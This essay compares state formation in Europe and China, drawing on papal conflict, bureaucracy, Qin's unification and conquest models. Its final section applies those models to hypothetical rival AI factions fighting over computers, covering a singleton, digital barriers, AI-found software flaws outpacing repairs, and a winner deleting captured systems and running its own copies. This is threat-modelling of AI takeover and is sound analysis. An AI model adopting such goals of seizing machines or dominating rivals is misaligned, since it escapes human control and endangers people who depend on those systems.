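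The popes' religious punishments had limited power. When Gregory VII excommunicated Henry IV in 1076, nobles began to desert the king, and his enemies elected a rival. When Gregory excommunicated him again in 1080, the princes stayed loyal to Henry. Popes therefore also made alliances, paid for armies, and called crusades against Christian rulers.

The danger to the papacy was greatest under the Hohenstaufen emperors, who tried to control both northern Italy and Sicily and so surround the pope's lands. Innocent IV sold the English king the right to invade Sicily for 90,000 pounds. The king couldn't pay, so the papacy backed Charles of Anjou instead, and the Hohenstaufen line ended in defeat in 1268. While the emperors were fighting in Italy, princes and cities took over local government. Popes treated most other kings better because they wanted allies against the emperor. France and England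 could therefore become more centralised while Germany and Italy broke up.

To test this, Grzymala-Busse divided western Christendom into cells of 100 by 100 kilometres and counted the state borders that crossed each one between 1000 and 1800. She measured papal conflict by counting wars that popes fought or sponsored, crusades against particular rulers, and attempts to depose kings, over rolling five-year periods. An incident that fits several categories can count up to three times. She then compared each cell with itself over time, which removes the influence of permanent features such as mountains and soil.

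| Period | Other factors included | Extra borders per papal conflict | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1350 | Secular war | 0.139 | 0.045 |
| 1000–1350 | Secular war, parliaments, cities, membership of the Holy Roman Empire | 0.184 | 0.053 |
| 1450–1750 | Secular war | 0.540 | 0.082 |
| 1450–1750 | Secular war, parliaments, cities, membership of the Holy Roman Empire | 0.462 | 0.083 |

In the medieval period, a cell had about two borders on average. By the larger estimate, five or six more papal conflicts were associated with one additional border. Secular wars had no clear relationship with the number of borders. For the later period, the relationship with papal conflict disappears once Grzymala-Busse adds a measure of Protestantism. Papal conflict and Protestantism overlapped so closely after the Reformation that this test can't separate them.

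The medieval result is fairly precise, but there are reasons for caution. The full dataset has over 105,000 observations, while the medieval estimates use only 1,650. An estimate for the whole period from 1000 to 1800 uses 456 observations and is about twenty times as large as the medieval one, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the sample. The comparison with secular war is also uneven, because the secular war variable records whether fighting took place in the previous 150 years. This is much coarser than a five-year count and could hide a real effect.

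Popes might also have attacked rulers who were already losing control, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Grzymala-Busse replies that popes targeted the emperors because they were powerful, and that the empire broke up only after the papal campaigns of the late twelfth century. But the same article describes Italy as having no ruler for twenty years after Henry III's death, and dates the first moves towards self-government in its cities to that time, before the fight over bishops began. In Italy, at least, rule was already weak before papal conflict weakened it further.

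A comparison with other Christian lands supports the same conclusion. In Byzantium and Russia, the Orthodox Church had an organised clergy but never became independent of the ruler. Scheidel, whom Koyama quotes, concludes that a church was more likely to interfere with state formation where rulers were less able to tax and coerce. Grzymala-Busse's data can't test this, because they leave out the lands of the Eastern Church. Hoffman finds a similar pattern outside Christianity. Japan's unifiers crushed the armed monks who resisted them, and Ottoman sultans could appoint and dismiss their chief religious official.

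The papacy is a good explanation of how Europe's division became harder to reverse, but it couldn't have caused the original division, which was already five centuries old when the cardinals began to elect popes. A pope had even helped Charlemagne create his empire in 800. Later popes, however, had their own aims, and they used their own resources against the German emperors when those emperors had the best chance of dominating the continent.

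### Loyalty and hatred

Hoffman attributes Europe's division mainly to western Christianity and to cultural evolution during the centuries without strong states. By culture he means preferences and beliefs that people acquire by imitating what is common or successful. Cultural evolution took generations, unlike political learning, which a ruler could achieve in a few years.

The argument starts with a problem for war leaders who had no tax revenue. They could reward some followers with plunder or land, but everyone in the group benefited from protection, including men who avoided the fighting. Economists study this problem with an experiment in which ten people receive $20 each, and every dollar someone puts in a common pot pays 30 cents to each of the ten. If all of them contribute everything, each ends up with $60. If nine do so and one contributes nothing, the shirker ends up with $74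 and the others with $54 each.

In a typical version of the game, average contributions fall from about $10 to less than $2 by the tenth round. They usually recover if players can punish shirkers, even when punishing costs the punisher money. Hoffman thinks punishment also sustained cooperation in early medieval war bands. Groups whose members fought bravely, hated outsiders and punished cowards won more often, and other groups copied them or disappeared. Over time, western Europe filled with groups that were good at fighting each other and hard to combine under one ruler.

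The best modern example is the Turkana, herders in East Africa with no central government. Their raiding parties have a median size of 248, and most of the men are not relatives or daily companions. They punish deserters by shaming, beating or fining them. People can therefore organise fairly large wars without a state, though early medieval Europeans may have done so for different reasons.

Hoffman admits that the direct evidence is limited. Apart from modern historians' descriptions, it consists of what the Roman writer Tacitus said about the Germans and of graves in which men were increasingly buried with weapons. The rest of the argument relies on experiments and mathematical models. Tacitus wrote around 98 CE, almost four centuries before the last western emperor lost power, so he can't show what happened after Rome fell.

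The experiments don't show a divide between Europe and China either. Players in Boston, Zurich and the Chinese city of Chengdu punished people who contributed little, while players in Athens and Muscat punished people who contributed a lot. All the players were modern, as no such experiments exist for earlier periods.

Such a culture may also have been too weak to explain the failures of Justinian and Charlemagne, because it had had little time to form. Hoffman cites research from New Guinea to argue that it could have formed in 500 to 1,000 years, but Justinian's reconquest began within 60 years of 476, and Charlemagne became emperor only 324 years after that date. Loyalty within a group can also help build an empire as well as prevent one. Turchin expects the most cohesive groups to form along hostile frontiers and then conquer their neighbours.

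The theory still depends on the loss of taxes, because a strong state could have paid soldiers and ended the small wars. Hostile local loyalties are therefore better seen as a possible result of early division. They might have helped preserve that division, but nobody has measured how much.

### Officials who could serve any dynasty

China also went through long wars, but Hoffman argues that they left behind different incentives. The Qin and Han dynasties had created a central bureaucracy whose officials depended on the government for income and status. If invaders overthrew the dynasty, the officials could keep their positions by working for the invaders. Roman landowners had less reason to save their empire because they could retire to their estates and live well without it.

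This is why the Manchus could keep the Ming administration running. But officials who could serve any conqueror could also serve a regional king, as they did in the several states that divided China for most of the period between the Han and the Sui. A bureaucracy therefore made China easier to reunify but didn't guarantee that anyone would do it. It is still the strongest institutional explanation for the early reunifications, because it was in place before the Han fell.

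Later governments made it harder for officials to build their own power. From the Sui dynasty onwards, the "rule of avoidance" barred county magistrates from serving in the county where they were born, and a later rule limited them to three years in one place. Unlike European lords, magistrates had no land or soldiers to pass on to their heirs.

Examinations strengthened this system. Under the Tang, a few great families still influenced top appointments, but the violence at the end of the dynasty wiped them out. The Song then filled the government with officials who had passed examinations. These officials came from many families and had similar training, so an emperor could easily replace any one of them. The change came too late to explain why the Sui reunified China in 589, and it depended partly on who happened to die in the late Tang wars.

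The common script was older. Qin standardised writing along with weights, measures, coins, laws and the calendar. People who spoke very differently could read the same characters, so an official could send and receive orders in a region whose speech he didn't understand. Educated Europeans also shared a written language, Latin, but it didn't unite them politically. A shared script was most useful to rulers who already had officials to read it.

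Hoffman cites a finding that neighbouring regions of China with the same soil quality and elevation are 89 percent similar ethnically, compared with the 71 percent expected from the pattern elsewhere. The likely reason is that Chinese governments spent centuries promoting a common culture through education and migration. If so, unification produced much of this uniformity, which could then have made the next reunification easier. But easy travel across the northern plains might also account for some of the uniformity.

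### Clans and corporations

Chinese and European societies were also organised differently below the level of the state. Stanford FSI's *Two Paths to Prosperity*, a summary of the 2025 book of that name by Avner Greif, Mokyr and Tabellini, contrasts Chinese clans with European guilds, universities and self-governing towns. It calls the European groups *corporations*, meaning associations of unrelated people who cooperate for a particular purpose. Clans and corporations both provided education, religious services, help for the poor and ways to settle disputes.

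Chinese clans and European cities had different effects on central power. Clans helped officials collect taxes, but they had no territory of their own and usually shared local power with other clans. A European city could have its own courts, taxes and militia, and kings had to bargain with it for money. By the end of the fifteenth century, at least 25 assemblies represented such self-governing groups in Europe's main principalities. The Church had also contributed to this by discouraging marriage between cousins, which weakened large kin groups.

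Mokyr and Tabellini cite seven villages in northern China where, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, almost half of the local leaders owned less land than the village average. These leaders owed their position to age or to a large clan, which suggests that authority didn't depend on controlling territory. For Europe, Mokyr and Tabellini cite a count of states that ruled at least one sizeable city. The number rose from about 20 in the twelfth century to almost 50 in the fourteenth, a period when self-governing cities were also spreading.

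These figures describe the two societies well, but they don't show whether clans or corporations changed the number of states. The theory is mainly meant to explain why autocracy took hold in China and representative government in Europe. Mokyr and Tabellini say that Europe was already divided and that social organisation "amplified" the initial difference.

The dates support this more modest claim. Gaddo (2026), in a review also titled *Two Paths to Prosperity*, says the book's core claim is that the divergence began earlier than many accounts allow. Clans and corporations both spread after about 1000, well before the Industrial Revolution but five centuries too late to explain why Europe divided. The book's theory does help with two facts that the steppe theory left unexplained. Self-governing cities, along with the papal wars, could account for the rising number of European states after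 1100, and clans and examinations could help explain why China's periods of division became shorter.

### Whether secure rulers keep a country united

Ruixue Jia, Gérard Roland and Yang Xie explain the Chinese examinations as a way for emperors to protect themselves. Their model, set out in *A Theory of Power Structure and Institutional Compatibility* (2021), has a ruler, an elite, the common people and a challenger who wants to change the political order. The ruler's power is more absolute if people who defy him lose more of what they have.

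Suppose, using invented numbers, that the common people have a payoff of 2 and would lose 80 percent of it, or 1.6, by defying the ruler. If the ruler raises their payoff to 5, they stand to lose 4, so they have a stronger reason to support him. Under a weaker ruler who could take away only 20 percent, the same improvement would raise the possible loss from 0.4 to just 1. The elite can see that the people are likely to side with the ruler, so it becomes less willing to help a challenger.

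An absolute ruler therefore gains more from improving commoners' position relative to the elite. This would explain why China had weaker protection against its rulers than Europe did, but also let commoners sit its examinations, had mostly free peasants and had less concentrated land ownership. The published version by Jia, Roland and Xie (2024) keeps this central result.

To check the model, Roland and colleagues compare China and Europe on how often they had wars, how likely a ruler was to be deposed in a given year, and how well unified rule survived. They find that autocratic rule was more stable in China, especially from the ninth to the fourteenth century. In VoxEU's *Institutions and power structure*, they describe data on wars and fragmentation as "consistent with" the model. That cautious wording is fair, because China and Europe differed in many other ways and the survival of unified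 rule is part of what needs explaining.

The model also takes the ruler's power as given, so it doesn't explain why Chinese rulers became more powerful. In an extended version, stability in one period can affect the distribution of power in the next, so a small early difference could grow.

Secure rulers don't necessarily produce large states, though. According to figures in Hoffman's book, violent deaths among European kings fell from 23–25 per thousand years of rule in the seventh century to fewer than 3 in the sixteenth. The continent remained divided nonetheless. Stable government could preserve however many states existed when it took hold, which was one in China and many in Europe.

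## Alliances, reforms and chance

Stable government could preserve a single Chinese state only after someone had created one, which happened in 221 BCE. In *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005), Hui argues that from 656 to 221 BCE China was a system of sovereign territorial states similar to early modern Europe's. In both systems, rulers fought constantly, replaced feudal ties with territorial governments, and joined forces against states that grew too strong. Only China's system ended in an empire, but Hui thinks China could have stayed divided and Europe could have been unified.

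### What stops a conqueror and what helps one

*Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, a 2004 article by Hui, describes two obstacles to conquest. Weaker states balance against the would-be conqueror, and expansion becomes harder as it proceeds, because armies lose strength far from home and each new province adds people who may resist. Many theorists of international relations assume that these obstacles always stop conquerors in the end.

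Hui objects that alliances are hard to organise. Every threatened state wants the conqueror stopped but would prefer that others did the fighting. It may stay neutral, give up a province in return for peace, or *bandwagon*, which means siding with or submitting to the strongest state.

The conqueror can also act to overcome both obstacles. It can make separate deals with its enemies to keep them from uniting. It can use bribery, deception and massacre to win wars more easily and stop the losers from recovering. Most important, in Hui's view, it can reform its government to get more soldiers and taxes from its people. Hui distinguishes such reforms from expedients that raise an army quickly but weaken the state later.

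| What the ruler needs | Reform | Expedient |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Conscripting subjects | Hiring mercenaries through contractors |
| Money | Taxing people directly and indirectly | Selling the right to collect taxes, borrowing |
| Officials | Appointing by merit | Selling offices |

From 1494, the French kings and the Habsburgs relied mainly on expedients such as hiring mercenaries, borrowing and selling offices. Unpaid mercenaries mutinied, lenders took control of future taxes, and the crown couldn't take back an office without compensating the buyer. On this account, Europe's would-be conquerors were often too weak to absorb a major rival even before a coalition formed against them.

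This part of the argument works best for the sixteenth century. By the eighteenth, according to Hoffman's figures, European governments taxed heavily and supported large armies, yet the continent stayed divided. Hui's distinction between expedients and reforms is also partly made in hindsight. She counts borrowing as an expedient in France but as a reform in Britain, because British officials raised money directly from the wider population. That difference is real, but the distinction would be more convincing if we could tell a reform from an expedient before knowing who won.

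### How Qin won

For three centuries, China's would-be conquerors failed much as the theorists would expect. An alliance led by Qi stopped the southern state of Chu in 656 BCE, and Jin stopped it again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 but overextended itself, and its neighbour Yue conquered it in 473. In the middle of the fourth century, Qi twice stopped Wei's attempts to take over its neighbours, and an observer at the time would have had little reason to expect a single empire.

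Qin, in the far west, seemed unlikely to unify China. It had lost a large area beside the Yellow River to Wei between 419 and 385. Its reforms began in 356 and borrowed heavily from Wei's. Officials governed through prefectures, counties, townships and villages, down to the individual household. The government gave land to every registered man, then taxed almost everything above subsistence. One estimate puts the tax burden at nearly two-thirds of a household's output, but historians have not studied the burden systematically. Men had to serve in the army, where they could earn land and honours for victories and faced torture or death for desertion.

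Qin then became much more aggressive. It had started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357, but it started 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221, and won 47 of them. Other states responded to these 51 wars with alliances only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three beat it without stopping its rise. Its six main rivals also attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars. Qin often invaded a state that was already fighting someone else, so it won so often partly because of good timing.

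Qin also used tricks to beat stronger opponents. In 341, a Qin commander who doubted that he could defeat Wei's army invited its general to peace talks and took him prisoner. In 312, the two strongest states, Chu and Qi, were allied against Qin. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to leave the alliance. Chu agreed but received only 6 *li*. It attacked Qin in revenge and lost, and Qi did not help.

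Other states still thought Qi at least as dangerous as Qin. In 284 an alliance crushed Qi, which removed one of the few states that could match Qin. In 279 Zhao agreed to a peace that left Qin free to seize the western half of Chu. Qin attacked Zhao in 262 and made little progress for two years. It then bribed officials at Zhao's court to have the commander dismissed, and Zhao suffered a crushing defeat in 260.

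By 257 BC Qin held about half the system's territory, but in 247 an alliance under a single general from Wei defeated it and pushed it back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance broke up. Hui regards unification as more or less inevitable only after this.

The final campaigns began in 236. An adviser, Li Si, had warned Qin's king that the other states might recover and form another alliance if he moved slowly. Qin conquered Han in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221.

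The earlier turning points could have changed the outcome more easily than the one in 247. If Chu had refused the offer in 312 and the alliance of 284 had spared Qi, Qin would have faced two large rivals with good reason to cooperate. If the general from Wei had kept his command in 247, the allies might have delayed Qin for decades, but Qin would still have been the largest state.

### Whether reforms explain the result

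Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that other warring states also adopted these reforms. If so, the reforms alone can't explain why Qin won. Hui accepts that Qin's rivals reformed too, but argues that Qin reformed more thoroughly and that the others couldn't catch up later. By 284, when Qin had clearly become the main threat, all its rivals except Zhao had suffered heavy defeats. Qin also killed captured soldiers in large numbers so that defeated states could not rebuild their armies.

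Widespread reform may better explain why some state unified China than why that state was Qin. All the major states had built fairly coherent administrations, so a conqueror could take over a whole kingdom and turn it into prefectures and counties. European conquerors usually had less administration to take over. The reforms would then have made unification easier for any winner, while timing, deception and its rivals' mistakes helped Qin win.

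### Why weaker states resist or submit

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues expect weaker states to ally against the strongest state where there are several cores, as in Europe, and to side with it where one core dominates, as in northern China. Once a single state holds the dominant core, no other core can support an ally strong enough to make resistance worthwhile.

Their example is the Three Kingdoms period (220–280 CE), after the fall of the Han. Wei, a later state with the same name as Qin's old rival, held the north, while Wu and Shu held much of the south and west. Wu and Shu allied against Wei, but they could resist only until Wei recovered its strength and could use the resources of the northern plain. Wei conquered Shu in 263. The Jin dynasty then replaced Wei's rulers and conquered Wu in 280.

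This example shows an alliance failing against a dominant core, which supports half of the argument. It is weaker evidence of bandwagoning, because Wu and Shu resisted Wei for decades instead of siding with it.

The argument is also a conjecture, since the paper's model doesn't include alliances. The paper still suggests that balancing in China was probably never a Nash equilibrium, in which no ruler could do better by changing strategy alone.

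Hui's evidence makes "never" hard to accept, because Chinese states balanced successfully several times between 656 and 284 BCE, with the same plains and rivers. The authors' argument applies only once a single state holds the northern core, so it can't explain how one state got ahead of the rivals it had shared the core with for centuries. Qin also took half of Chu, in the south, before it defeated Zhao, in the north, so it didn't unite the north first.

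### Conquest on a network

A model in which rulers choose whether to fight can make some of these arguments more precise. *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2021) represents kingdoms as points in a network, where a link between two kingdoms means that either can attack the other. Kingdoms that don't share a land border can also be linked, because better ships or weapons can let a ruler reach a distant kingdom.

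In each round of the model, a randomly chosen ruler can stay at peace or attack neighbours one after another. The winner of a war takes the loser's whole kingdom, including its links to other kingdoms. If the ruler stays at peace, another ruler gets the choice, and the game ends when no ruler wants to attack.

If two rulers have resources x and y, the first wins with probability

x^γ / (x^γ + y^γ)

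When γ is 1, this is the contest function that the fractured-land simulation uses on flat land. A higher γ gives the side with more resources a greater advantage. A ruler with twice an opponent's resources wins 59 percent of the time if γ is 0.5, 67 percent if it is 1, 80 percent if it is 2 and 94 percent if it is 4.

War also favours the richer ruler when γ is above 1 and the poorer one when it is below 1. Suppose one ruler has 60 units of resources and another has 40. If γ is 1, the richer ruler has a 60 percent chance of ending up with all 100, so its expected resources stay at 60. If γ is 2, they rise to about 69, and if γ is 0.5, they fall to about 55.

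Dziubiński and colleagues prove that when γ is above 1 and every kingdom can be reached from every other, directly or through other kingdoms, one ruler ends up with everything. The richest ruler always gains by attacking. The others know this, and waiting only lets their enemies grow, so even weak rulers attack as soon as they can. Suppose three rulers have equal resources and γ is 2. A ruler who attacks the other two in turn has a 50 percent chance of winning the first war and then an 80 percent chance of winning the second, which gives a 40 percent chance of beating both. A ruler who waits for the other two to fight and then attacks the winner has only a 20 percent chance of winning.

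When γ is below 1, kingdoms can benefit from waiting, and several may survive in peace. Numerical examples suggest that this is more likely when they have similar resources. The paper found no clear evidence of γ's value in real wars, but it cites the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's view that an army twice as large as its opponent almost never lost, which would imply a high value.

The proof shows that, in this model, a mountain range with a single pass can change who wins but not whether someone eventually conquers everyone, because the kingdoms on either side are still connected. If γ was above 1 in Europe, something other than such barriers must have kept the continent divided.

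One possibility is the damage that wars cause. In the paper's three-ruler example, kingdoms A, B and C lie in a line, and A can reach C only through B. A has resources of 10, C has 9, and γ is 16, an extreme value that gives A an 84 percent chance of beating C. Each war destroys 20 percent of the two sides' combined resources. The table shows what A can expect to have after its best attack on C, directly or through B, compared with 10 if everyone stays at peace.

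| B's resources | Loss in each war | Can A reach C directly? | A's expected resources | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No | 19.2 | Attack B, then C |
| 1 | 20% | No | 5.9 | Peace |
| 3 | 20% | No | 14.1 | Attack B, then C |
| 1 | 20% | Yes | 12.8 | Attack C |

In the second case, A would almost certainly beat B but have only 8.8 left, making it weaker than C. B acts as a buffer because it is too poor to be worth conquering. Once B's resources exceed about 1.79, they are worth an attack. B also stops protecting C if A can attack C directly. Qin's small neighbour Han could not protect the east because Qin also bordered Chu and Zhao.

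Alliances are the other possibility. Suppose γ is large, and whenever one ruler considers an attack, all the others can pool their resources in defence. One ruler will then conquer the rest only if it starts with more than half of all resources. The attacker may need much less if allies can join forces only when they are connected without going through its territory. For example, if five kingdoms lie in a line and the middle one has 3 units of resources while the others have 1 each, the middle kingdom has 43 percent of all resources. It can still defeat each side separately, because each side has only 2 units.

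A 2019 version of *The Strategy of Conquest* applies the model to Qin and includes estimates of army sizes in the late Warring States period. Qin and Chu had 800,000 soldiers each, Qi 600,000, Zhao 500,000, Wei 400,000, and Han and Yan 300,000 each, so Qin had about 22 percent of the total. These figures probably overstate the armies Qin faced at the end, when Han and Wei had each shrunk to the size of a single prefecture. But they suggest that Qin won because it fought its rivals separately. Qin first invaded Chu with 200,000 men against about 500,000 and failed, and it needed 600,000 for the second invasion.

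In the model, a conqueror attacks weak states first when γ is above 1. Qin started with Han, as predicted, but it conquered Chu before Yan, although Yan had less than half as many soldiers. The authors accept that distance also affected the order.

The alliance version of the model is closer to Europe, where coalitions repeatedly formed against the strongest state. It fits Qin's rivals less well because it assumes that threatened rulers can form an alliance without giving anything up. Hui's figures show that Qin's rivals rarely managed to form one, although geography did not prevent it.

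### Odds, dates and winners

Structure and chance can both matter if geography sets the odds of reunification and chance decides when it happens and who achieves it. Suppose a divided China had a 50 percent chance of reunifying in any century and Europe had a 5 percent chance. China would still have a one in eight chance of staying divided for three centuries, as it did after the Han, and Europe would have about an even chance of staying divided for fourteen centuries.

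The claim that the odds were the same in both regions is harder to defend. The three main periods of division that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues list for China after 221 BCE lasted 574 years in total, and each ended in reunification. Europe was divided for 1,435 years, from 476 to 1911, without a lasting reunification. If reunification had been equally likely in any year of division in either region, the chance that all three would happen in China would be about (574/2,009)³, or 2 percent. This figure is rough, partly because scholars chose to compare these two regions after seeing how different they were.

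The calculation counts against the idea that each reunification was a separate accident, but one early accident could still have made the later reunifications more likely. Hui argues that the administration Qin created helped the Han and later dynasties rebuild the empire after the Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BCE. If Qin won by luck and its institutions then held China together, Chinese history after 221 BCE would look much the same as if geography had favoured unity all along.

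Other regions could help distinguish the two explanations. If geography mattered most, large empires should also re-form in regions with a compact core, even if conquerors there inherited little administration. Northern India partly supports this prediction, although its exposure to the steppe may also explain why empires re-formed there. If inherited institutions mattered most, reunification should depend more on whether tax registers and trained officials survived the last collapse than on the shape of the land.

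A more direct test would be a simulation that starts with the Chinese states of about 350 BCE and lets them form alliances, reform and deceive one another. Researchers could remove Qin's advantages and count how often another state unified China within a few centuries. They would need thousands of runs because results vary randomly. If Chu, Qi or Zhao usually took Qin's place, geography would be the better explanation. If China usually stayed divided, Hui would be right that its unity depended on events that could easily have gone differently.

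## Barriers and distance between rival AI systems

Geography made conquest in Europe harder. Mountains and seas made many attacks fail, armies lost strength as they marched away from home, and a conqueror had to commit soldiers and money to hold a defeated country. If rival AI systems ever fought over the machines they run on, the strongest might absorb the others unless something other than geography made conquest similarly hard.

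*AI factions*, meaning groups of AI systems that act for shared goals against other such groups, are hypothetical, and no conflict between them has happened. One possible end state is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the rest to create one. A singleton would be a hegemon over the whole world, but it could also be a human government.

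In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues (2025) start from many agents instead of one. They treat conflict as one of three ways groups of advanced agents could go wrong, alongside miscoordination and collusion. They expect people to build such agents, though they don't necessarily want this. The comparison with Europe and China is an analogy, and only some parts of it have direct evidence.

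### What would make an attack fail

In the fractured-land simulation, rough terrain raises the chance that a war ends without a winner, and seas also make wars less frequent. Several kinds of digital barrier could have similar effects.

| Barrier | Effect on an attacker | Closest historical equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Captured data is unreadable | Officials who flee with the tax registers |
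| Access rules | An intruder can use only part of a system | Fortified towns inside an invaded province |
| Isolated networks | There are few ways in | A sea with few safe crossings |
| Incompatible systems | A method that works on one system fails on the next | Too little grass for Mongol horses |

Isolation may matter most, because it determines how much of a faction is exposed to attack. In the simulation, most of a large state's cells lie in its interior, where they are safe behind the border. If all of a faction's machines were on a completely open network, a rival could reach each one directly. Putting them behind a few guarded connections would give the faction something like an interior.

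An open network would also have no buffer states. In the model of conquest by Dziubiński and colleagues, a poor kingdom could protect its neighbour only if the attacker had to go through the poor kingdom first.

These barriers work only while attackers can't find flaws in them, and AI has become much better at finding them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, language models found under 20 percent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. In six months, the company's models found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. People had checked only about 6,000 of them.

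Fixing the flaws takes longer still. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected partners access to a powerful model for this work. The security firm VulnCheck's review of the results, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

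These figures make the lag look worse than it is. The fixes amount to 0.6 percent of all findings, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a finding can enter the ledger before Anthropic has told the software's maintainers about it. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the same figures, adds that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also fix flaws in their own products without listing them in the ledger. It accepts part of VulnCheck's criticism but says another part is based on a misreading of Anthropic's numbers. Even so, only 15 new fixes in about two months suggests that discovery is far ahead of repair.

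If people find 100 flaws a month and each takes three months to fix, about 300 known flaws are open at any time. If AI raises the number found to 1,000 a month and each still takes three months to fix, about 3,000 are open. A rival that found the same flaws independently could use them before they are fixed.

Not every open flaw leads to a successful attack, though. VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not consider the reported problems vulnerabilities. But the low number of exploited flaws is weak evidence about a war between AI factions. Anthropic tells maintainers about flaws privately and gives them time to fix them, while a hostile faction would keep its discoveries secret and save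 them for an attack.

An AI faction might close the gap by repairing its own software without waiting for people. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, provides some evidence against this. The researchers asked two leading models to fix six serious and complex flaws, varying the instructions and the amount of feedback. The rate of complete repairs was low. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, and sometimes changed how the program behaved. However, the researchers chose hard cases, and Anthropic has since released newer models than the Anthropic model they tested.

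Defenders can also prove that software is free of certain flaws, which used to take experts years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. A computer can check each step of these proofs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

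The proofs go further than ordinary testing. Programmers often test a library by feeding it huge numbers of varied inputs and recording which ones make it crash, but they can't try every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where such tests feed in data, and show that for every input under 64 megabytes the program will finish normally there, without a crash or a memory error.

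This guarantee applies only to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux, and real machines may differ from the model. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a company that sells this kind of work, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. A proof that a program won't crash also doesn't show that it is secure, because a program can run without crashing and still reliably show private files to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

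In 2026, AI seems to favour attackers against most existing software, because people find flaws faster than they repair them. It seems to favour defenders where someone has proved that the software has the right properties, but little software has such proofs. Both conclusions depend partly on how fast people work. Two AI factions that found, checked and repaired flaws without human help could work much faster, and this evidence doesn't show whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

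### What remains of distance

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed that a country's military strength is greatest at its home base and declines with distance, a pattern he called the *loss-of-strength gradient*. His diagram, described in *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016), shows a world of only two countries, A and B, at points on a line.

Suppose A has strength H at home, B has strength K, and the distance between them is d. If each loses s units of strength for every unit of distance, they are equally strong at a distance from A of

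x = d/2 + (H − K)/(2s)

Suppose A has a strength of 100 at its base, B has a strength of 60 at its own, and the bases are 100 units apart. Each side loses s units of strength per unit of distance from its base. If s is 1, they are equally strong 70 units from A, so B can hold the last 30 units of the line. If s is 0.5, B can hold only the last 10. If s is below 0.4, A is stronger than B even at B's base. A fall in s can therefore turn lasting division into domination even if neither side's resources change.

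Distance hardly weakens a signal in this way. Süleyman's army needed months to reach Vienna, whereas light in an optical fibre can travel halfway around the world in about a tenth of a second. An AI faction could plan an operation on one continent and direct it on another with almost no loss of strength, so s would be close to zero for this kind of work.

But the machines themselves sit in buildings and depend on local electricity. Someone on site can disconnect them, and a faction on another continent can't prevent this unless it has people or robots there. Boulding's gradient would still be steep for anything that requires physical force, whoever owns the buildings.

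In the fractured-land simulation, σ is the share of a state's resources that counts across a strait, and it can represent both situations. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues set σ at 0.33, partly because moving an army across water takes ships, good harbours and favourable weather, none of which signals need.

Suppose, for example, that a faction with 70 units of resources at home and 30 abroad fights abroad against a rival with 60 units there. If each home unit counts as 0.33 of a unit abroad, the faction's effective strength is 30 + 0.33 × 70, or 53.1. Under the simulation's contest function, its chance of winning on open ground is 53.1/(53.1 + 60), or 0.47. If home units count fully, its strength is 100 and its chance rises to 0.63.

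| Share of home resources that counts | Strength abroad | Chance of winning, no barriers | Chance of winning, strong barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.33 | 53 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 0.43 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

In the last column, barriers are strong enough to make two wars in three end in stalemate. They cut each side's chance of winning to a third of what it would otherwise be, so they don't change who is the favourite. Changing σ can, because the faction with more resources overall is the favourite only if more than about 43 percent of its home resources count abroad.

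The right value of σ would depend on what decides the conflict. If the outcome depended mainly on finding and repairing flaws, the 70 units at home could do that work from anywhere, and σ would be close to 1. If the rival's human allies could switch off the captured machines, σ would be close to 0. A real conflict would probably involve both, so no single value of σ can represent distance between AI factions in general.

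Boulding thought the United States would gain more from stationing forces in Europe than from increasing the total number of its forces. An AI faction could similarly acquire machines near its rival, but they would help in a physical struggle only if someone there was willing to protect them.

### Holding captured machines

Hoffman argued that early modern rulers rarely absorbed large defeated kingdoms because occupying them cost too much. Captured machines might be much cheaper to hold. A winner with full control of them could delete the loser's systems and run copies of its own, which would already be trained and obedient. If it captured all 60 of its rival's units in the example, it could have 160 working for it almost at once.

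The simulation assumes that conquered land immediately adds its full productivity to the winner's strength. That is unrealistic for medieval kings, but it could describe captured computers fairly well. If so, the feedback that let large states grow larger would be stronger between AI factions than it was in Europe.

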